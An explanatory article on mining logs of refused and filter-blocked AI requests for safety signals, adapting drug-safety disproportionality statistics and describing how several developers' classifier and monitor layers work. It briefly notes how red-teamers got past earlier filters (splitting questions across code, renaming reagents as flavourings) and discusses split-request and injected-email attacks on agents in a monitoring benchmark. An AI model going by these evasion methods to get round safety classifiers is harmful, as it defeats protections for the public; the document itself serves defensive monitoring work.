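# Using Logs of Blocked AI Outputs to Monitor Harm After Deployment

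## What a block log records, and how drug-safety reporting works

A block log records the requests an AI model refused and the requests, outputs or actions a filter stopped. Companies that run large language models for the public accumulate these logs as a by-product of their safeguards. The logs matter for safety after release because they contain traces of people trying to misuse a model and of models attempting things they should not. A developer could search a block log for signals, which are pieces of information that suggest a new or changed risk worth investigating but fall well short of proving harm.

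Drug regulators have kept a comparable record since the 1960s. They collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and companies, and search them for combinations of drug and reaction that appear more often than expected. This field, pharmacovigilance, has well-tested methods and a long list of known mistakes. How much of this experience applies to AI depends on how entries get into each kind of record, and the two processes are quite different.

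### One request, several records

Deployed systems use several layers of safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes three for biological and chemical risks. The model is trained in what to decline. Automated filters scan user messages, calls to outside tools and the model's final output. Automated systems and human experts later scan conversations, and the experts can ban accounts. The card's description of these safeguards does not list the fields that each layer stores, so the following example is invented, including its numbers, but its layers match the card's.

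At 14:02 on a Tuesday, a user of a company's research app asks how to get a higher yield when growing a certain virus in cell culture. A safety classifier, a separate automated system that reads requests or outputs and decides whether to flag or block them, labels the request as dual-use biology (knowledge with both legitimate and harmful uses) and scores it 0.48. The developer blocks requests only at 0.70 or above, so this one passes. The model could refuse, but it answers, first in textbook terms and then in increasing laboratory detail. An output filter scores the reply as the model writes it. The score rises to 0.83, and the filter cuts the reply off. Six days later, a reviewer with training in biology reads the account's conversations, finds ordinary vaccine work, and marks the block as a false alarm.

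| Layer (all entries invented) | Time | Category | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request filter | Tue 14:02:07 | dual-use biology | 0.48 | passed |
| Model | Tue 14:02:09 | none | none | answered |
| Output filter | Tue 14:02:21 | high-risk dual use | 0.83 | reply cut off |
| Offline review | Mon 10:15 | vaccine research | none | false alarm, account kept |

Each row would also include the model version and an account number. An account number does not always identify one person, because when a company builds an app on the model, thousands of people may reach it through a single account. OpenAI added a safety identifier field to its programming interface so that app makers can tell their end users apart. OpenAI may withdraw access from app makers that decline to use the field after repeated requests for harmful biological information.

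If the model had refused, the log might have contained nothing. A refusal is ordinary text, and it is logged only if another program recognises and labels it. The output filter would not have blocked a polite refusal. Better refusal training can therefore reduce the number of entries in the output filter's log even when users make exactly the same requests.

### Flagged and blocked

A filter strong enough to catch disguised attacks is usually a language model itself, and running one on every exchange takes a lot of computation, so developers put a lighter check in front of it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe, a small calculation on numbers the model already produces internally as it writes,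 scores every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a small language model that Anthropic trained for the purpose. The system then combines the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and refuses if the result is high enough.

Anthropic tried this on real traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 in a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores live traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and 0.05% counted as refused at the end. In a million queries, that is about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals, or 110 escalations for each refusal. The paper uses "flagged" for both, so anyone who finds the word in a log needs to know which one it refers to.

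A flag means something different in other designs. OpenAI's first tier is a topic classifier, so a flag there means only that the conversation is related to biology. A reasoning model then works out which category of biological threat the reply falls into, if any, and the category determines whether the user may see it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's test of a filter for requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe decides on its own whether to block or allow the clear cases, and passes only the uncertain ones, about 8%, to a language model. Some blocks in that design therefore depend on the probe alone, whereas in Anthropic's design every refusal has also gone through the second classifier. A log that doesn't record which stage made the decision will mix blocks of different reliability.

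Anthropic's public summary gives the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, which would make every one of those refusals a mistake. But the paper defines it as the share of all production queries refused, and some unknown number of the refused queries were real attacks.

OpenAI's tests suggest how many false alarms a block log can contain. On examples that OpenAI picked for their difficulty, its reasoning monitor caught 84% of the dangerous content (its sensitivity, which OpenAI calls recall), and 65% of what it flagged was dangerous. About a third of the flags were therefore false alarms, which OpenAI says it accepted so that the monitor would miss less. The share of false alarms in ordinary traffic would differ, but it is hard to guess whether it would be higher or lower. Most ordinary conversations are easier to judge, which lowers the share, but real attacks are also much rarer,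 which raises it.

### When the model answers part of the question

Refusals seem easy to count when a model either answers or declines. OpenAI moved away from this two-way choice with GPT-5 in August 2025. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain why in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, using two prompts about pyrotechnics that ask for the same technical details. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered the neutrally worded prompt in full but flatly refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. The wording decided the outcome because o3's training had centred on the user's apparent intent.

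Safe-completion training centres on the answer instead. During training each reply receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

A plainly dangerous reply has *s* = 0 and gets no reward, however useful it is. A bare refusal is safe but gets little reward, because *h* is low. When a full answer would be too unsafe, the model does best by offering harmless help, such as a general explanation or a pointer to the relevant standards. OpenAI teaches the model three ways of responding: a direct answer, a high-level answer without the operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. For instance, if a user asks about the most effective strategies of car thieves, the model may give only a broad overview of commonly known methods.

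It is not obvious how a block log should record a reply that falls between a refusal and a complete answer. Yuan and colleagues graded safe replies on a four-point scale: 1 for a hard refusal, 2 for safety education without direct help, 3 for a partial answer or a useful alternative, and 4 for a complete answer. They compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. On malicious prompts, the model trained to give safe completions scored more than a full point higher. A program that counted hard refusals would very probably have recorded less blocked misuse for that model, although both models received the same prompts.

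OpenAI's policy still calls for a polite refusal when a user states an intention to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. Hard refusals may therefore become rarer, and each one more informative. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a similar shift in a growing line of research that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. To record these models' responses properly, a log needs a graded field (full answer, partial answer, refusal) instead of a yes-or-no field.

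### Whether a refused request is a case

Before anyone can count events, they need a case definition, which is a rule for what counts as an event. *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance* (Ball and Dal Pan, 2022), written by two officials of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes how this works for drugs. Reviewers list the clinical features that fit a particular reaction, such as anaphylaxis after a flu vaccine, and compare each report with the list.

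A harmful request that the model refused is hard to classify in a block log. People who study misuse will count it as a case because someone attempted misuse, while people who study harm will not. People who study model failures will consider the refusal a success and be more interested in events like the virus example, where the model supplied the detail and only the output filter stopped it.

In October 2026, three researchers at Oxford had to settle this question to score monitoring systems. For *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) assembled about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks step by step. In some, a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. In others, a malicious instruction reaches the agent inside an email or some other tool result. The researchers count only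 the agent's actions as harm, so an attacker's message alone never counts. They also tested monitors on refusals by taking 548 of the split-request transcripts, cutting each one off at the agent's first harmful step, and putting a refusal there. Any flag on these transcripts is a false positive. If an agent refuses only after taking harmful steps, flags on those steps are valid.

Pramod and colleagues set each monitor's threshold to flag at most 10% of ordinary harmless transcripts. On most of the underlying models, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28–48% of the conversations that ended in a refusal at the first harmful step. Monitors that judged the conversation as a whole flagged 82–99% of them on nine models. These monitors also gave the refusal message a suspicion score of 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10 on all but the smallest model. Pramod and colleagues plausibly suggest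 that when an agent declines because the requests look like fraud, a monitor looking for intent treats the reply as confirmation of fraud.

Whether flags on requests the model refuses are errors depends on how the flags are used. If a flag halts a session or calls in a human reviewer, it is mostly an error, because it interrupts someone whose request the model was about to decline anyway. The paper acknowledges this drawback in its ethics statement. If the flag feeds a record of attempted misuse, a monitor that flags nine in ten refused attempts does nearly what an investigator wants.

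Even the action-judging monitors' flags look less mistaken when examined. They almost always fell on steps before the refusal. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags of this kind on harmful transcripts and found one unfounded. Eighteen concerned preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or searching for a target's login details, which the labelling rule had deliberately placed before the start of harm.

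The percentages should not carry much weight, because a single model, Google's Gemma 4, wrote all the transcripts, and AI raters marked where harm began. In a check on 40 transcripts, different models agreed on the exact message 67.5% of the time. Better data would not settle the dispute over what to count. The workable answer is to keep separate tallies of attempted misuse and harm, with a refused harmful request as a case in the first and a non-case in the second, because a single total of "incidents" hides the choice between them.

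### How drug-safety reporting works

Drug regulators faced the problem of rare events long before AI developers did. According to *An interpretable machine learning framework for adverse drug reaction prediction*, trials before approval typically enrol hundreds to low thousands of people for weeks to months, and often leave out children, older adults, pregnant women and people who take several medicines.

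The number of patients in a trial limits how rare a reaction it can detect. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, cite the "rule of 3", which states that if none of *n* patients has a reaction, the true risk could still be as high as 3/*n*. If the risk is *p*, the chance that none of the *n* patients has a reaction is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* is close to e^(−pn). That chance falls to 5% when *pn* reaches about 3. So a trial of 3,000 patients with no reactions rules out, with 95% confidence, only risks above 1 in 1,000. For a risk of 1 in 10,000, *Statistician expert witnesses in agreement on relative hazards* puts the requirement at 30,000 to 50,000 patients.

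Suppose a drug destroys the liver of one patient in 10,000. A trial of 2,000 people would have an 82% chance of including no such case, but if a million people then took the drug, about 100 of them would lose their livers. Tests of AI models before release can miss rare harms for the same reason, and also because the testers' prompts may not resemble what users go on to ask.

The thalidomide disaster of around 1960, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects, was probably one of the main reasons governments set up spontaneous reporting, according to *Information about ADRs explored by pharmacovigilance approaches*. A spontaneous report is a report of a suspected drug reaction that a doctor, patient or company sends to a safety database. The World Health Organization's database dates from 1968 and held over 40 million reports at the end of 2024, according to *VigiBase*, a profile of the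 database. The European Union's database holds more than 31.2 million, according to the European Medicines Agency.

Under FDA rules, as Ball and Dal Pan explain, a company must file a report once it has an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, an adverse reaction and a suspect product. It adds any other relevant information available and follows up to fill the gaps. Company staff also classify the reaction by whether it is serious and whether it is expected, meaning that the drug's official prescribing information already mentions it. Much of this goes into coded fields that follow an international standard, and the rest, often including valuable details, goes into a free-text narrative. Whether the drug caused the reaction remains largely a matter of expert judgement.

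The database is poorly suited to measuring how often adverse events happen. The FDA warns that its reports include duplicates, are unverified, and cannot be used to calculate rates of occurrence. Calculating a rate means dividing the number of events by exposure, which is how many people took the drug and for how long. Spontaneous reports supply only the number of events, and that number is incomplete because, as the FDA notes elsewhere, time on the market and publicity both affect whether people report.

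Suppose, with invented figures, that drug A has 60 reports of liver damage among 3 million patients and drug B has 20 among 200,000. Drug A has more reports, but drug B has five times as many per patient. Even the per-patient comparison fails if doctors report more readily on B because it is new. In a notice on its public dashboard, quoted in the Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*, the FDA therefore tells visitors not to use the data alone to compare event rates between products or over time. Because the reports don't show how many people take each drug, analysts compare reports with other reports. They look for disproportionality, which means that a drug and a reaction appear together more often than expected from the rest of the database.

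### Blocks as near misses

A drug report starts when a person notices an injury and suspects a cause, whereas a block is recorded when a classifier stops an attempt. A drug report needs a suspect product, an identifiable patient, a reporter and an adverse reaction. In a block, the model is the suspect product, the account usually identifies a user, and the classifier could arguably count as the reporter. There is no adverse reaction, so a block is closer to what safety engineers call a near miss, an event that could have ended in harm but did not.

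Near misses are worth collecting because they are much more common than injuries. But learning from them assumes that failed attempts resemble successful ones, which is doubtful for AI misuse. The testers Anthropic employed to break its earlier filters got through by scattering fragments of a question across computer code, or by having the model refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings. Someone reading a log full of bluntly worded requests would have had little warning of either trick.

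A block log also depends on a single safety classifier, which determines both whether an event enters the log and which category it receives. If the classifier fails to recognise a harmful request and the model answers it, the log has no entry. With drugs, a doctor or patient notices the reaction, company staff code it, and the regulator's reviewers make their own assessment, so one of them may correct another's mistake. The classifier's categories are also defined before the events occur. OpenAI's biological taxonomy has three main ones (weaponization, high-risk dual use and low-risk dual use), and a form of misuse that nobody foresaw will fall into the nearest of them or into none. A doctor who sees an unknown reaction can at least describe it in the report's narrative.

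The AI developer has two advantages over the drug regulator. It can usually count all the requests its model received, which gives it the exposure figure that spontaneous reports lack, so Anthropic's 0.05% is a proper rate, though only of blocks. Where the developer stores the conversation, a reviewer can also read the exchange word for word rather than a summary. The developer loses this second advantage with customers who have a zero data retention agreement, because it does not store their requests and outputs. OpenAI screens its model's outputs for these customers for biological and chemical risks and can act on what it finds, but it keeps no copy of the text for anyone to re-examine.

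## Rifabutin and uveitis: testing whether a combination is reported too often

In 1993 a US government task force recommended a daily dose of the antibiotic rifabutin for people with advanced HIV infection, to prevent a bacterial infection related to tuberculosis. Some people who took it developed uveitis, a painful inflammation of the eye that can cause temporary or permanent loss of vision. In 1994 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) warned doctors in a notice, *Uveitis Associated with Rifabutin Therapy*, which reported an average onset of two to four months after treatment began. Uveitis was rare at the recommended 300 mg a day, but the CDC told doctors to watch for it in patients taking higher doses together with certain other drugs, and asked them to report cases to the FDA.

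A regulator that receives such reports must judge whether there are too many of them. People who have never taken rifabutin also get uveitis, and patients with advanced HIV often take several drugs at once, so a single report is weak evidence that rifabutin was the cause. The regulator also cannot calculate a rate, because it does not know how many patients took the drug.

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, introduced a method that works without the missing number, using rifabutin and uveitis as the example. They sorted the spontaneous reports in the UK's Yellow Card database into a table with four cells.

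| Number of reports | Uveitis | All other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Rifabutin | a | b |
| All other drugs | c | d |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the share of rifabutin reports that concern uveitis, divided by the same share for all other drugs:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

As a hypothetical example, if uveitis accounted for 10% of the reports on rifabutin and 0.1% of the reports on all other drugs, the PRR would be 100. The formula does not include the number of patients taking rifabutin. If twice as many people took the drug, *a* and *b* should both roughly double, and the ratio would stay about the same.

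Evans and colleagues required at least three reports of the combination, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the four counts differ from those expected if the drug and reaction were unrelated. Chance alone produces a value of 4 or more slightly less than one time in 20. Each criterion covers a weakness in the others. A common reaction with thousands of reports can have a very large chi-squared with a PRR of only 1.1, and a single report on a rarely used drug can produce a very large PRR.

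According to CIOMS (2010), a handbook from an international working group on drug safety, Finney proposed the same comparison in 1974 as "reaction proportion signalling", and Evans rediscovered it in 1998. Before computers were widely used, Napke designed a cabinet for Canada's reporting system with a slot for each pair of drug and reaction. Coloured tabs on severe or unusual reports helped staff see where those reports were accumulating.

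Evans and colleagues call every combination that meets their criteria a signal. CIOMS treats the statistical result as a reason to investigate, and reserves the word for combinations that still look suspicious after someone with medical knowledge has examined them. The stricter usage is safer, because publicity, a coding habit or chance can produce a disproportionate number of reports.

### The same table for a block log

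In an invented example, a developer's block log for one quarter contains 40,000 blocks. Model A accounts for 2,000 of them, and 40 of those concern requests about toxins. The other models together have 160 toxin blocks.

| Number of blocks (all invented) | Toxins | All other categories | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |
| All other models | 160 | 37,840 | 38,000 |
| Total | 200 | 39,800 | 40,000 |

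Toxins make up 2% of model A's blocks and 0.42% of the other models' blocks, so the PRR is 4.75. Chi-squared is about 95. The combination easily meets all three criteria that Evans and colleagues used.

Many analysts prefer the reporting odds ratio (ROR), which uses odds instead of shares. Model A has 40 toxin blocks to 1,960 others, and the rest have 160 to 37,840:

ROR = (a / b) ÷ (c / d) = ad / bc = (40 × 37,840) / (1,960 × 160) ≈ 4.83

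The two measures nearly agree because toxins are a small share of everyone's blocks. When a category makes up a large share, the ROR moves further from 1 than the PRR does. *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025), a search for drugs linked to a dangerous breakdown of muscle, uses the usual 95% confidence interval for the ROR:

exp( ln ROR ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d) )

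For model A, the interval runs from about 3.4 to 6.8. Nearly all of its width comes from the smallest count, the 40 toxin blocks, because 1/40 is much larger than the other three fractions. Analysts often use the lower end as their threshold. For rifabutin and uveitis, in US reports from 2004 to 2024, even the lower end was about 82.

Bate and colleagues introduced the information component (IC) in 1998 at the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs the World Health Organization's database. The IC starts from an expected count. Toxins make up 200 of the 40,000 blocks in the whole log, or 0.5%. If model A had the same share, it would have 10 toxin blocks:

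E = (a + b)(a + c) / N = (2,000 × 200) / 40,000 = 10

It has 40, four times as many. The IC is the base-2 logarithm of observed over expected, so an IC of 0 means that the count is exactly as expected, and each further unit means a doubling. Model A's IC would be 2. In practice analysts use a slightly more cautious version, which Norén and colleagues (2013) proposed for observed-to-expected ratios of every kind. It adds one half to both counts:

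IC = log₂ [ (O + ½) / (E + ½) ] = log₂ (40.5 / 10.5) ≈ 1.95

The ratio of 4 is lower than the PRR of 4.75 because the expected count is based on the whole log, which includes model A's own blocks. This difference hardly matters in a drug database with thousands of products, but it matters a good deal for a developer with only five or six models, one of which carries most of the traffic. The observed-to-expected ratio can never exceed N / (a + b), so if one model accounts for 60% of all blocks, its ratio cannot go above 1.67 even if every toxin block in the log belongs to it. The PRR and the ROR have no such ceiling, so they are the better choice for a developer's main model.

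### Small counts and millions of tables

With 40 blocks, all three measures lead to the same conclusion. They differ when counts are small, as most counts in drug safety are. Suppose model B is a little-used version with an expected count of 0.01 toxin blocks, and one toxin block occurs. The observed count is 100 times the expected count, although a single curious user could have caused that one block.

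Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026), in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*, use these same two numbers to explain shrinkage, which means pulling an estimate towards 1 when there is little evidence behind it. Before looking at a combination, the analyst assumes a range of plausible values for its true ratio, centred on 1. This is the prior. The analyst then updates the prior with the counts. With the prior that Tan and colleagues choose, the ratio of 100 falls to

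(1 + 0.5) / (0.01 + 0.5) ≈ 2.94

This is the same arithmetic as in the cautious version of the IC. The prior in effect adds half a block to both the observed and expected counts. A single block can therefore never give a ratio above 3, however small its expected count. For model A, the ratio only falls from 4 to 3.86.

The prior also gives an interval around each estimate, which acts somewhat like the three-report rule. With two blocks, the lower 95% limit of the ratio stays below 1 however small the expected count is, but with three it can rise above 1 if the expected count is below about a third.

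CIOMS illustrates the process with real reports of back pain in people taking suprofen, a painkiller. Before any suprofen reports arrived, the IC was 0 with a wide interval. In mid-1983, reports of other reactions to suprofen began arriving and raised the expected count for back pain, so the IC became negative. The first report of back pain made the IC positive late that year, when the database held only 46 suprofen reports. The lower limit of the interval rose above zero in the last quarter of 1985, with the third report of back pain.

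So shrinkage can delay detection. A simple ratio would have flagged suprofen two years earlier, along with many combinations that meant nothing. CIOMS finds that shrunken and unshrunken measures tend to give similar results once a combination has about five reports. For an AI developer, the delay is tolerable for most categories, but hardly for a detailed request about a biological weapon, which a reviewer should read the first time it appears, whatever the statistics show.

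The other reason for caution is the number of tests. CIOMS describes a database with about 15,000 drug names and 16,000 reaction terms, which gives 240 million possible tables. A developer's log is smaller, but if it covers 40 models and products and 250 kinds of block (invented figures), there are still 10,000 tables to check. If combinations are flagged using the lower end of a 95% interval, chance alone could flag about 2.5% of the ordinary ones, which would be about 250 false alarms at every check.

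The muscle-breakdown study dealt with this by setting strict criteria: a lower limit above 1, more than 100 reports of the reaction for the drug, and a *p* value below 0.01 after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each *p* value by the number of tests. These criteria suit a retrospective study of a well-known reaction. A developer who applied them to misuse would miss most new kinds, because these begin with few cases.

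Shrinkage removes many of the false alarms that come from tiny counts, but a fixed prior does not adjust for the number of tables the analyst searches. Tan and colleagues warn that the PRR and the ROR can produce too many false discoveries because they treat each combination separately, and that the original Bayesian method behind the IC may also fail to control false discoveries.

DuMouchel's empirical Bayes method (1999) goes part of the way to solving this, because it estimates the prior from the whole database. It treats each count as a random draw from a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events, with mean λ × *E*, where λ is the true ratio for that combination. It then assumes that the λs come from a mixture of two groups:

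g(λ) = ω × Gamma(λ; α₁, β₁) + (1 − ω) × Gamma(λ; α₂, β₂)

In a typical database, the first group holds the great majority of combinations, with ratios near 1, and the second holds the few with high ratios. The method finds the five values (ω, α₁, β₁, α₂, β₂) that best fit all the counts together. It then calculates how likely each combination is to belong to each group and shrinks its ratio accordingly.

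The method shrinks a high ratio strongly toward 1 when almost every ratio in the database is close to 1, and less when high ratios are common. The usual summary is an average, the EBGM (empirical Bayes geometric mean), with a lower limit, the EB05. According to the National Academies, the drug company GSK uses this method, but its researchers also check every signal medically because the data always contain biases.

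DuMouchel's prior has two groups, which may be too few. Tan and colleagues point out that many cells of a drug table are zero because the combination is impossible, such as an injection-site reaction to a pill, and the prior has no group for these. An AI table would have the same problem. A model that cannot produce images will never have a blocked image, so the analyst should leave that cell out instead of treating the zero as evidence of safety.

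### Choosing the "drug" and the "reaction"

The formulas work for any two labels, so a developer has to decide which labels to compare. The obvious substitute for the drug is the model version, but it could also be a product (such as a coding assistant or chat app) or a tool the model can use (such as a web browser). The substitute for the reaction could be a block category (such as toxins or phishing) or a cluster, which is a group of similar texts that a program has put together without preset categories. Clusters are more likely to reveal new kinds of misuse.

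Narrow labels produce small counts. Drug safety researchers reduce this problem by arranging drugs in a hierarchy. Bangard, Svendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting adverse high-order drug combinations from individual case safety reports*, use a classification with 6,809 entries, from single ingredients up to the organ or system that a drug acts on. They note that paracetamol alone might show a weak association while painkillers as a whole show a stronger one. A developer could similarly test each model version, then the model family, then every model with a particular tool.

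A product and a tool often appear in the same block, and the statistics may then point to the wrong one. Estacio-Moreno, Toussaint and Bousquet (2008), in *Mining for Adverse Drug Events with Formal Concept Analysis*, found this problem in French drug reports. An earlier analysis had linked sucralfate, a stomach medicine, to a low platelet count, but every affected patient had also received the blood thinner heparin. It had also linked opium to diarrhoea, but the manufacturer had added the opium to colchicine tablets to reduce the diarrhoea that colchicine causes. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it attached an extra safety check only to its riskiest product, because the check would then seem to be linked to a great many blocks.

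Estacio-Moreno and colleagues reduced such errors by grouping the drugs and reactions that the same patients shared before calculating any ratios. Bangard and colleagues use a regression model that estimates each drug's contribution and then whether the combination adds anything more. The regression would suit agents well, because a model and a tool may each produce an ordinary number of blocks alone but an unusual number together.

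Finney specified in 1974 that the numbers should be of cases or reports, not combinations of drug and reaction, because one report can list several drugs and several reactions. The main danger in a block log is repetition, because a user whose request fails will often reword it and try again. The 40 toxin blocks for model A could therefore come from 40 people or from one. The confidence interval is calculated as if the blocks were independent events, so it is far too narrow if they are not.

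Drug databases contain duplicate reports as well. *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide*, a study of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, removed 3.4 million duplicates from 21.6 million records in the FDA's database, about one in six. A developer could count each account once per category per week, but this would undercount misuse when many people use the model through one company's account.

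### How often the measures are right

Evans and colleagues tested their criteria on 15 drugs new to the UK market with the highest levels of reporting. Between 1996 and 1998, 481 combinations met the criteria. The researchers found that 70% were reactions doctors already knew about, 13% probably came from the disease the drug was treating, and 17% needed further investigation.

The 70% is encouraging because it is evidence that the method picks out real reactions. But it is a share of what the method found, so it does not show how many known reactions the method missed. The 15 drugs were also the ones with the most reports, and any statistical method works best with plenty of data. The 17%, about 80 combinations, might have been new to the regulator, but the figures do not show how many turned out to be genuine reactions.

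Estacio-Moreno and colleagues applied nearly the same criteria to a much smaller set of 3,249 French reports, and 593 of the 842 patterns linking drugs and reactions passed. So many passed because 527 drugs and 639 reactions were spread over so few reports. Most expected counts are then tiny, and almost any combination that occurs three times will have a PRR above 2. The researchers looked up 95 of the patterns with one drug and one reaction, and found that 61 (64%) were already known. The other 34, such as a fast heartbeat after the anaesthetic lidocaine, were not in the literature. A developer with a new product and a few thousand blocked outputs should expect an equally long list of patterns that pass.

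Researchers need a reference set to measure what a method misses. This is a list of combinations, some known to be real and others known to be false. They run the method on old reports and count how many of each it picks out. CIOMS reviewed the published tests, most of which used real past reports in this way, and found that performance varied too widely for any single figure to represent the field. Experts had not agreed on how to build a reference set. The results also depended on the database, the threshold and the level of detail in the reaction terms, so someone who tries enough settings can usually find one that confirms what they already believed.

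CIOMS also raises the harder question of whether the statistics find a problem earlier than an attentive reviewer would. This is difficult to answer by testing on old reports, because the files may not record when a reviewer first became suspicious.

No reference set of this kind exists for block logs, but a developer could make one more easily than a drug regulator can, since a regulator can hardly cause adverse reactions on purpose. The developer could have testers send a known number of requests of a new kind through ordinary accounts, then check whether they show up in the weekly ratios.

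Even when the statistics are sound, reports alone cannot establish that a drug caused a reaction, how often the reaction occurs, or how drugs rank by risk. As disproportionality studies multiplied in medical journals, some authors used them to draw these conclusions. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* calls this "spin" and warns that it can cause unjustified alarm.

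The READUS-PV guideline (2024) aims to improve how researchers report disproportionality analyses, but does not prescribe how to conduct them. *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* describes how 34 experts from universities, drug companies and regulators agreed on a checklist of 14 items for articles and four more for abstracts. It is too early to say that the guideline has helped much. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* objects that nobody has shown that the checklist reduces false positives or makes the findings more useful.

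Its limits on interpretation apply almost unchanged to AI. From the toxin table, an analyst can conclude that toxins make up a larger share of model A's blocks than of other models' blocks, but not that model A attracts people who want to make toxins, receives toxin requests more often, or is more dangerous than the other models.

### When the developer knows the total traffic

An AI developer may not need these ratios. Regulators need them because they don't know how many people took a drug, but a developer could divide the number of toxin blocks by the number of requests.

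Adding traffic to the invented example shows that the objection is largely right. Suppose model A handled 20 million requests in the quarter and the other models handled 80 million.

| All figures invented | Model A | All other models |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 20 million | 80 million |
| Toxin blocks per million requests | 2 | 2 |
| Other blocks per million requests | 98 | 473 |

Toxin requests get blocked equally often on model A and on the others. The PRR is 4.75 only because model A has unusually few blocks from the other filters, perhaps because its customers are mostly businesses that rarely set them off. An analyst who saw only the first table would have sent reviewers to look for a toxin problem that does not exist.

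The PRR can also miss a general rise in misuse, because it only compares categories' shares of blocks. If model A had four times as many blocks per request in every category, including toxins, its PRR for toxins would be exactly 1. So a developer that knows how many requests each model receives should look at blocks per request first.

The ratio can still help distinguish a change in the filters from a change in users' behavior. If a developer makes model A's filters stricter, so that they block twice as many requests in every category, all of model A's block rates double even though its users have not changed. The PRR stays the same because the factor of two cancels. Real adjustments seldom affect every category equally, but a rate that jumps while the ratio holds steady gives the developer some reason to check the filter before attributing the jump to users.

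Total traffic can also be the wrong denominator. Suppose a company launches a feature for chemistry students on model A. Requests about chemistry rise, and so do toxin blocks per million requests, even if each chemistry question is no more likely than before to be harmful. The right denominator would be the number of chemistry questions, which the developer only has if a program also classifies harmless requests by topic. Without that count, the developer can still remove part of the effect by comparing the ratio of toxin blocks to other chemistry blocks on model A with the same ratio on other models.

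The ratio is most useful to people outside the company. A regulator or a shared incident database might receive block counts by model and category, while the developers keep their traffic figures as trade secrets. It would then be in almost the same position as a drug regulator in 2001. It would not need the individual records. Tan and colleagues show how to build the tables from the totals that the World Health Organization and European databases publish for each drug and reaction, and similar totals from AI developers would be enough to calculate a PRR, a ROR or an IC.

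Comparing one company with another would be risky, though. One developer may file a request under "toxins" that another files under "dual-use biology" or does not block at all, and the ratio would then measure the difference between their categories. An outside body would do better to compare each developer with its own past. According to CIOMS, Patwary suggested in 1969 using two-by-two tables to follow how reporting on a drug changes over time. Here, the table would compare the current quarter with earlier quarters instead of one drug with all others. If toxins made up 0.4% of a developer's blocks last year and 2% this quarter, the outside body would have good reason to ask why.

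It should also ask for the total number of requests to each model, which would have been enough to show that model A had no excess of toxin blocks.

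## Masking: how a flood of reports hides other signals

The PRR compares one drug's reports with those for all other drugs, so it can change even when nothing about that drug has changed. If another drug attracts thousands of reports of a particular reaction, that reaction takes up a larger share of the comparison group. The expected count for that reaction then rises for every other drug, and a drug-reaction combination that used to stand out may no longer do so. Drug safety researchers call this masking, or competition bias. Evans described it in the 2001 paper that introduced the PRR, according to *A mathematical framework to quantify the masking effect* (Maignen, Hauben and Dogné, 2017).

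Wang, Hochberg and colleagues (2010) explain masking with illustrative figures in *An Experimental Investigation of Masking*. Drug A has 20,500 reports, of which 500 (2.4%) mention a certain reaction. In the whole database of 1,053,000 reports, 13,000 (1.2%) mention it. The ratio of these shares is 1.98, just below the usual threshold of 2. But 2,500 of those 13,000 reports concern drug B. Without all 22,500 of drug B's reports, the reaction's share of the database falls to 1.0%, and drug A's ratio rises to 2.39.

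*Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of masking in the World Health Organization's database. Statins, which lower cholesterol, are an established cause of rhabdomyolysis (muscle breakdown) and account for 43% of all reports of it. In 2003 the database had 15 reports of rhabdomyolysis with the antidepressant venlafaxine, fewer than the expected 23. When the statin reports of rhabdomyolysis were removed, 14 venlafaxine reports remained against an expected 6, which was enough for a statistical signal. With the statin reports included, the signal did not appear until 2010.

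### The toxin table after a campaign

In the invented toxin table, model A had 40 toxin blocks out of 2,000 and a PRR of 4.75. Suppose someone now runs a script that sends toxin requests to another model, model C, and the filter blocks 3,000 of them.

| Number of blocks (all invented) | Toxins | All other categories | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |
| All other models | 3,160 | 37,840 | 41,000 |

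PRR = (40 / 2,000) ÷ (3,160 / 41,000) ≈ 0.26

Model A's expected number of toxin blocks has risen from 10 to 149, and its IC has fallen from 1.95 to about −1.9, so Model A now appears to have an unusually small toxin problem. If the analyst removes the campaign, the PRR returns to 4.75. A far smaller campaign would also have hidden the signal, because 223 extra toxin blocks on other models are enough to push the PRR below 2.

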